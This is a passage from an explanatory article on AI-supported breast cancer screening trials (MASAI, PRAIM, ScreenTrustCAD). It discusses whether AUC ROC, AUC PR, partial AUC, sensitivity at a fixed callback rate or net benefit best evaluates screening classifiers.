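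Most of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening. Including interval cancers, the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which reduces but does not remove the concern about detecting harmless cancers.

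MASAI tested a whole procedure, not just a classifier. The researchers wanted radiologists to know which exams were high-risk, so that they would miss fewer cancers among those and raise fewer false alarms among the rest. This deliberately used the prevalence effect that Evans and colleagues studied. All the exams were read at one Swedish centre, so another programme using the same classifier might get different results.

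### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites, far more sites than in MASAI. Two radiologists read every exam, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI support. The software tagged exams as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer, and it warned radiologists who were about to dismiss an exam it rated highly suspicious.

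Radiologists could choose when to use the AI software, which made the groups hard to compare. Some used it to read exams tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. The researchers therefore adjusted the results for which radiologists had read each exam and whether the classifier had tagged it as normal.

| | AI-supported, unadjusted | Control, unadjusted | AI-supported, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
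|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Callbacks per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In PRAIM, precision with AI support was lower before adjustment but higher after it. The estimated 17.6% increase in the detection rate (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) barely changed under several alternative methods of adjustment, which makes it more credible. But the finding on precision depends on a statistical model, while MASAI's comes from random assignment. PRAIM's adjusted results and MASAI's both show a higher detection rate and higher precision with AI support. PRAIM did not yet have data on interval cancers, so it could not report sensitivity.

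### The classifier's own accuracy

None of these results gives the AUC ROC or AUC PR of the classifier alone. It is tempting to calculate one from MASAI's risk scores, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report for the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group:

| Risk score | Exams | Cancers found at screening |
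|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10, below the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 |
| Top 1% | 490 | 136 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUC ROC of about 0.95. But the classifier influenced which cancers the radiologists found. Exams with a score of 10 had a second reader, and radiologists were told to call back women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive. A cancer with a high score was therefore more likely to be counted than one with a low score.

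The count also leaves out interval cancers, which makes the area under the curve look larger because the classifier tends to score these cancers lower. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian exams, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers.

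Gatekeeper bias, on the other hand, works against the classifier. Radiologists called back only 189 of the 490 women in the top 1%, and 136 of those had cancer. If any of the other 301 had an undetected tumour, she would be counted as a false alarm. PRAIM has the same problem, because radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings they saw. The warnings they accepted led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses, a precision of 38%, but this excludes the warnings they rejected.

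A third study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to comparing a classifier with radiologists in live screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists its results for the classifier without either of the two usual readers. The detection rate was 4.43 per 1,000, compared with 4.50 for double reading, and the callback rate was 1.55%, compared with 2.93%. Precision works out at about 29% for the classifier and 15% for the two readers. However, radiologists met to make the final decision on exams that the classifier flagged, so the low callback rate partly reflects their decisions. These figures also describe only one threshold.

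Researchers can measure a classifier's own area more directly by running it on old exams with known outcomes. The Norwegian study found an AUC ROC of 0.928 for a newer version of Transpara when it counted both screen-detected and interval cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports an AUC ROC of 0.93 for another classifier on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams from Norway. Adding earlier exams made no significant difference, as in the DREAM challenge.

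MASAI could eventually provide such a test too. Lång and colleagues did not run the classifier on the control group's exams during the trial, but they plan to store the trial's mammograms for later analysis. Scoring the control exams would show how the classifier ranked cancers that radiologists had found without its help and those that surfaced between screening rounds. The scores would give the classifier's AUC ROC and AUC PR, but the radiologists would still have only one operating point.

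### Pooled results and the British trial

The pooled evidence looks less favourable to AI-supported reading than MASAI does. Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with 1.03 million exams and found almost no overall change in the detection rate (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.96 to 1.07) or in callbacks (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.15). But most of the studies were simulations on old exams, which are open to gatekeeper bias. Such studies can show that a procedure would still have detected most of the known cancers, but they are poorly suited to measuring the kind of increase in detection that MASAI found.

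ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that more randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. The British trial is meant to include about 700,000 women, more than six times as many as MASAI. If half of them had AI-supported reading and the interval cancer rates matched those in MASAI, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.99. That would be just enough to distinguish a 12% reduction in interval cancers from no reduction.

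## Whether AUC PR is the better measure when cancers are rare

Many machine learning papers take for granted that AUC PR is the better measure when positives are rare. If they are right, the 2019 NYU network's lower AUC PR would matter more than its higher AUC ROC. Other researchers argue that rarity alone is no reason to prefer either measure, and that the choice depends on which mistakes matter.

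### The argument for AUC PR

Saito and Rehmsmeier made one of the best-known arguments for precision-recall plots. They simulated two classifiers, each with an AUC ROC of 0.8. The "good early retrieval" classifier ranked many positives at the very top but gave others low scores. The "poor early retrieval" classifier gave few positives low scores but mixed many negatives into its top ranks. They tested both classifiers on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000.

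The ROC curves were the same in both tests. But at 50% sensitivity, the poor early retrieval classifier had about 160 false positives in the first test and 1,600 in the second, so its precision fell from about 75% to 25%. Someone looking at the ROC plot would see a false positive rate of 16% both times and might not notice that most of the cases flagged in the second test were false positives.

AUC PR also separates the two classifiers. Their score distributions imply these values:

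| | AUC ROC | AUC PR, 1,000 negatives | AUC PR, 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Poor early retrieval | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar pattern when they tested software that searches for the genes of microRNAs (short RNA molecules). On a set of 819 real genes and 11,060 decoys, two programs had almost the same AUC ROC (0.992 and 0.991), but the second had a higher AUC PR (0.976, compared with 0.945 for the first).

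The argument also applies to screening. US radiologists have a false positive rate of only 9.8%, but they call back about 18 women without cancer for each cancer they find, a ratio that precision reflects directly.

AUC PR does so less directly, because it averages precision over every threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* (Atiya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls reporting AUC PR alongside AUC ROC a minimum standard for AI that reads tissue slides. Its introduction takes an AUC PR of 0.30 to 0.33 to mean that two thirds of positive predictions are wrong. But a classifier with that AUC PR may not have that precision at any threshold. System A in the earlier example had an AUC PR of 0.31, with a precision of 100% at its first three cancers and below 3% at the other seven. The paper's methods section gives the correct interpretation.

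### Whether rarity inflates AUC ROC

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) that AUC ROC is not inflated when positives are rare. In their simulations, AUC ROC stayed the same whether positives made up 50%, 10% or 1% of cases, while AUC PR changed drastically. They say AUC ROC looks inflated only to people who treat AUC PR as the true score.

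They also show how the opposite impression can arise, by adding negatives to real antibody data in two ways. Negatives added at random left AUC ROC unchanged and lowered AUC PR, while copies of the lowest-scoring negative raised AUC ROC and left AUC PR unchanged. Datasets with rare positives often contain many easy negatives, so a high AUC ROC may partly reflect an easy test.

Screening populations also contain many easy negatives, which is why every classifier had a higher AUC ROC on the full NYU test set than on the reader set. This effect matters less when a classifier and radiologists read the same exams, since easy exams raise the AUC ROC of both.

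The two measures can also differ when positives are common. AUC ROC does not separate Saito and Rehmsmeier's two simulated classifiers even when half the cases are positive, but AUC PR does. The gap in AUC PR widens as positives become rarer, but it arises because AUC PR puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Whether that weighting is an advantage depends on how the scores will be used.

### How the claim spread

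McDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their theorems about how each area weights mistakes. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 stating that AUC PR is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The source cited most often for the claim was Davis and Goadrich, with 144 citations. They wrote that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when classes are imbalanced, but they did not say that the area under it is better for choosing between models. A reader can look at the thresholds they care about on the curve, but the area combines all thresholds into one number. The review shows that researchers have often repeated the claim without checking it, which is a reason to doubt the claim but does not prove it wrong.

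Researchers still differ in which measure they use. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) uses AUC ROC and cites McDermott and colleagues to justify the choice. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses AUC PR to select its classifier because many abnormalities are rare. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, describes AUC PR as preferable for rare but critical cases, but it also repeats McDermott and colleagues' warning about bias between groups and recommends reporting both measures.

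### Groups with different prevalence

That warning comes from a third theorem. Suppose a test set contains two groups, and the classifier's scores are perfectly calibrated in group 0, so that 2% of the members who score 0.02 are positive, 10% of those who score 0.10 are positive, and so on. A mistake is again a negative ranked directly above a positive. Let π₀ be the prevalence in group 0. As π₀ approaches zero,

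P(the correction that raises AUC PR most is between two members of group 1) → 1

If a group has very few positives, its calibrated scores must be low on average, so the top of the ranking fills with members of the other group, group 1. Correcting ranking errors at the top raises AUC PR the most, and these corrections increasingly involve only group 1.

McDermott and colleagues compared AUC PR with AUC ROC using simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. In one experiment, they corrected whichever mistake improved the chosen measure most, and repeated this 50 times. Choosing by AUC PR mainly helped the 5% group, while choosing by AUC ROC helped both about equally. In another, they shuffled the ranking slightly, kept the best of 15 shuffles and repeated this 25 times. Choosing by AUC PR left the 1% group with a lower AUC ROC than it had at the start. Each group had only 100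 or 200 cases, so the 1% group had only one or two positives.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public data sets and checked whether those with a high overall AUC PR tended to favour the sex or racial group with the higher prevalence. Results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence, but when prevalence differed more, AUC PR was more closely associated than AUC ROC with an advantage for the higher-prevalence group. The correlation between the prevalence gap and the size of this effect was 0.905, based on only eight comparisons.

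### Could AUC PR favour older women or obvious cancers?

The experiments did not involve mammograms, so applying their results to screening is an inference. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so a developer who chose between versions of a classifier by AUC PR might favour improvements among older women.

Suppose a test set has 50 cancers, and two versions of a classifier each correct one mistake by swapping a cancer with the cancer-free case ranked just above it. The first version moves up an older woman's tumour, which is the 5th cancer in the ranking, from rank 10. The second moves up a younger woman's tumour, which is the 20th cancer, from rank 200. The first swap raises AUC PR by about 0.0011, about 110 times as much as the second, which raises it by about 0.00001. Both swaps raise AUC ROC by the same amount.

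The real effect could be much smaller, because the theorem describes what happens as one group's prevalence approaches zero, and the difference in prevalence between women in their fifties and sixties is far less extreme. AUC ROC isn't neutral between age groups either. It gives each cancer equal weight, so a group with more cancers has more influence on the overall score.

The concern about obvious cancers follows more directly from how AUC PR works and does not depend on differences between groups of women. Radiologists would probably often find a classifier's highest-scoring cancers too. In the Norwegian exams, Transpara gave its highest risk score to most cancers detected at screening but to fewer than half of interval cancers, which surfaced between screening rounds. Moving one of the remaining interval cancers up the ranking could help a clinic more than moving an obvious cancer from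 tenth place to first, but it would usually raise AUC PR less.

Researchers could test both concerns by training several versions of a classifier and selecting one by AUC ROC and another by AUC PR. They would then compare the two at the same callback rate, reporting results separately for each age group and for interval cancers.

### What missed cancers and callbacks cost

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC ROC for the early screening of critical illnesses such as cancer. They reason that missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, so clinics will set low thresholds, and the mistakes that matter will be among cancers with low scores. They would use AUC PR where false positives are the worse error, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly drug trials.

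*Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* advises maximising sensitivity when screening for critical diagnoses, and precision when a positive result would lead to an invasive procedure. Mammography fits neither case well. A callback usually begins with more images, and in the German programme only about a quarter of the women called back had a biopsy. Missing a cancer is therefore worse than one unnecessary callback, but enough unnecessary callbacks would outweigh it. Radiologists in the studies described earlier had false positive rates from about 2% in Denmark to 10% in the United States.

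Neither area concentrates on that range. Take a classifier with an AUC ROC of 0.90 whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, and suppose that 0.8% of exams show cancer. Its AUC PR is about 0.18. The two areas come from these parts of the curve:

| False positive rate | Share of AUC ROC | Share of AUC PR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 1% | 80% |
| 2% to 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Above 10% | 94% | 5% |

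About 94% of AUC ROC comes from thresholds that would call back more healthy women than US radiologists do. About 80% of AUC PR comes from thresholds stricter than those of the Danish first readers. A clinic that used one of these stricter thresholds would miss at least 60% of the cancers in this example.

The argument from missed cancers against AUC PR and the argument from limited callbacks against AUC ROC are equally good. McDermott and colleagues are right that screening thresholds are low as probabilities of cancer, but because cancer is so rare, even a threshold of a few per cent is near the top of the ranking. If 30% of healthy women rank above a woman with cancer, her cancer will be missed. Moving her above half of those women would raise AUC ROC, but her cancer would still be missed.

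### Partial area under the ROC curve

Richardson and colleagues answer Saito and Rehmsmeier with a partial area, which leaves out the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is too high to be useful. If S(F) is the sensitivity at false positive rate F, and c is the highest acceptable rate, then

partial area = ∫ S(F) dF, from 0 to c

Dividing the partial area by c gives the average sensitivity over that range. With c = 10%, this is about 45% for the good early retrieval classifier and 18% for the poor one. The partial area therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, which AUC ROC cannot do, and unlike AUC PR it does not change with prevalence.

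The result depends on c. For systems A and B in the earlier example, the partial area up to a false positive rate of 10% is 0.03 for A and 0 for B. Up to 20%, it is 0.06 for A and 0.10 for B, because B finds all its cancers once its false positive rate reaches 10%. Researchers should therefore choose c before they see the results, based on the false positive rate a screening programme would accept.

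### Sensitivity at a fixed callback rate

A programme that can examine only a certain number of women may care most about how many cancers it finds among them. One can calculate this by flagging the highest-scoring women until the callback limit is reached:

sensitivity at callback rate c = cancers among the top c of scores / all cancers

The bell-curve estimates for the NYU reader study show how much the limit matters. With prevalence set to 0.8%, they give:

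| Callback rate | Average reader | 2019 network |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 28% |
| 4.2% (the German programme) | 41% | 42% |
| 10.3% (US screening) | 53% | 62% |

At the same prevalence, the estimated AUC PR was 0.19 for the reader and 0.09 for the network, which suggests a large advantage for the reader. Yet the two would find about the same share of cancers at the German callback rate, and the network would find more at the US rate. These are rough estimates from a difficult set of exams, so comparing the columns is more useful than relying on the exact percentages.

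A clinic's callback rate makes little sense on a set enriched with cancers unless the prevalence is adjusted. In *MAMMO*, Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2018) used exams from 8,162 British women, 1,677 of whom had cancer. Calling back 4.2% of those women would find about a fifth of the cancers at most. Kyono and colleagues limited the error rates instead. Their system decided which mammograms could skip a radiologist, and they trained it to send as few as possible to radiologists without raising the false negative or false positive rate above the radiologists' own.

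Another option is to limit the share of flags that are false. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) measures sensitivity under such a limit and argues that neither AUC ROC nor AUC PR suits a user who has one.

### Net benefit

A callback limit does not say whether a few more callbacks would be worthwhile. Net benefit answers this by putting cancers found and false positives on one scale:

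net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of women, TP is the number of cancers flagged and FP is the number of false positives. The threshold t is the lowest chance of cancer that would justify a callback. If t is 2%, the programme would accept up to 49 false positives to find one cancer, so each false positive offsets 1/49 of a cancer found.

System A finds 3 cancers among 1,000 exams with no false positives, and system B finds 10 with 99 false positives. Their net benefit is:

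| Lowest chance of cancer that justifies a callback | False positives accepted per cancer | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

B finds 7 more cancers with 99 more false positives, so it is better if the programme would accept more than about 14 false positives for each additional cancer. At a threshold of 10%, B has a negative net benefit, which is worse than calling back nobody.

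In the RSNA challenge, for example, the ensemble of ten algorithms had a lower F1 than the top algorithm alone, but it found more cancers, with about four more false positives for each additional cancer. The ensemble would have the higher net benefit for any programme willing to accept that ratio. If only 0.6% of cases had cancer, the ratio would rise to about 15 to one, so whether the ensemble is better depends on prevalence as well as on the programme's preferences.

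Choosing t is the hard part. The US figure of about 18 false positives per cancer is an average, and radiologists probably produce many more false positives for each of the last few cancers they find. Researchers can avoid relying on a single value by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision curve analysis. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians from several countries settled on a range of 5% to 40% for deciding on major surgery for ovarian tumours. The range for mammography callbacks would presumably be much lower, because a callback does far less harm than surgery.

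### Published guidance

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures by two criteria. First, a model with the correct probabilities should, on average, score at least as well as any other model. Second, a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the harm from errors. AUC ROC meets both criteria, and F1 is the only measure that fails both. Van Calster and colleagues object that AUC PR and partial AUC ROC favour some errors over others without stating how harmful each error is.

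*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) recommends reporting AUC ROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores for people with and without the disease. The version before publication makes the same recommendations.

They object that AUC PR relies on precision and sensitivity, which do not directly consider true negatives, and that true negatives matter in medicine. This objection is weaker than it looks because, in a given test set, the number of true negatives is the number of healthy women minus the false positives. A precision-recall curve therefore contains the same information as the ROC curve once the prevalence is known. Their objection to AUC PR's hidden weighting of errors is stronger.

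They object to partial area because any cut-off is arbitrary without knowing how much harm each type of error does. That is fair in principle, but in screening, existing callback rates give some idea of the false positive rate programmes will tolerate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, also favour a limited range, but of probability thresholds instead of false positive rates. They adapt the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, to cover only thresholds that a decision-maker might plausibly use.

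Other guidance is less specific. Kocak et al. (2025), in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, recommend using several complementary measures suited to the task. *TRIAGE*, a set of reporting recommendations, asks researchers to state why they chose each measure. McDermott and colleagues' advice is about which measure should be used to choose between models, and they also don't object to reporting AUC PR.

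The four recommended items are designed for models that estimate probabilities, so they only partly suit reader studies. Lunit's scores from 0 to 100 are not probabilities, and most radiologists record only a category or a decision. Researchers can still calculate net benefit from sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds the AI and the radiologists use, adjusted to the prevalence of cancer in screening, but they cannot draw a meaningful calibration plot for a radiologist who only decides whether to call a woman back.
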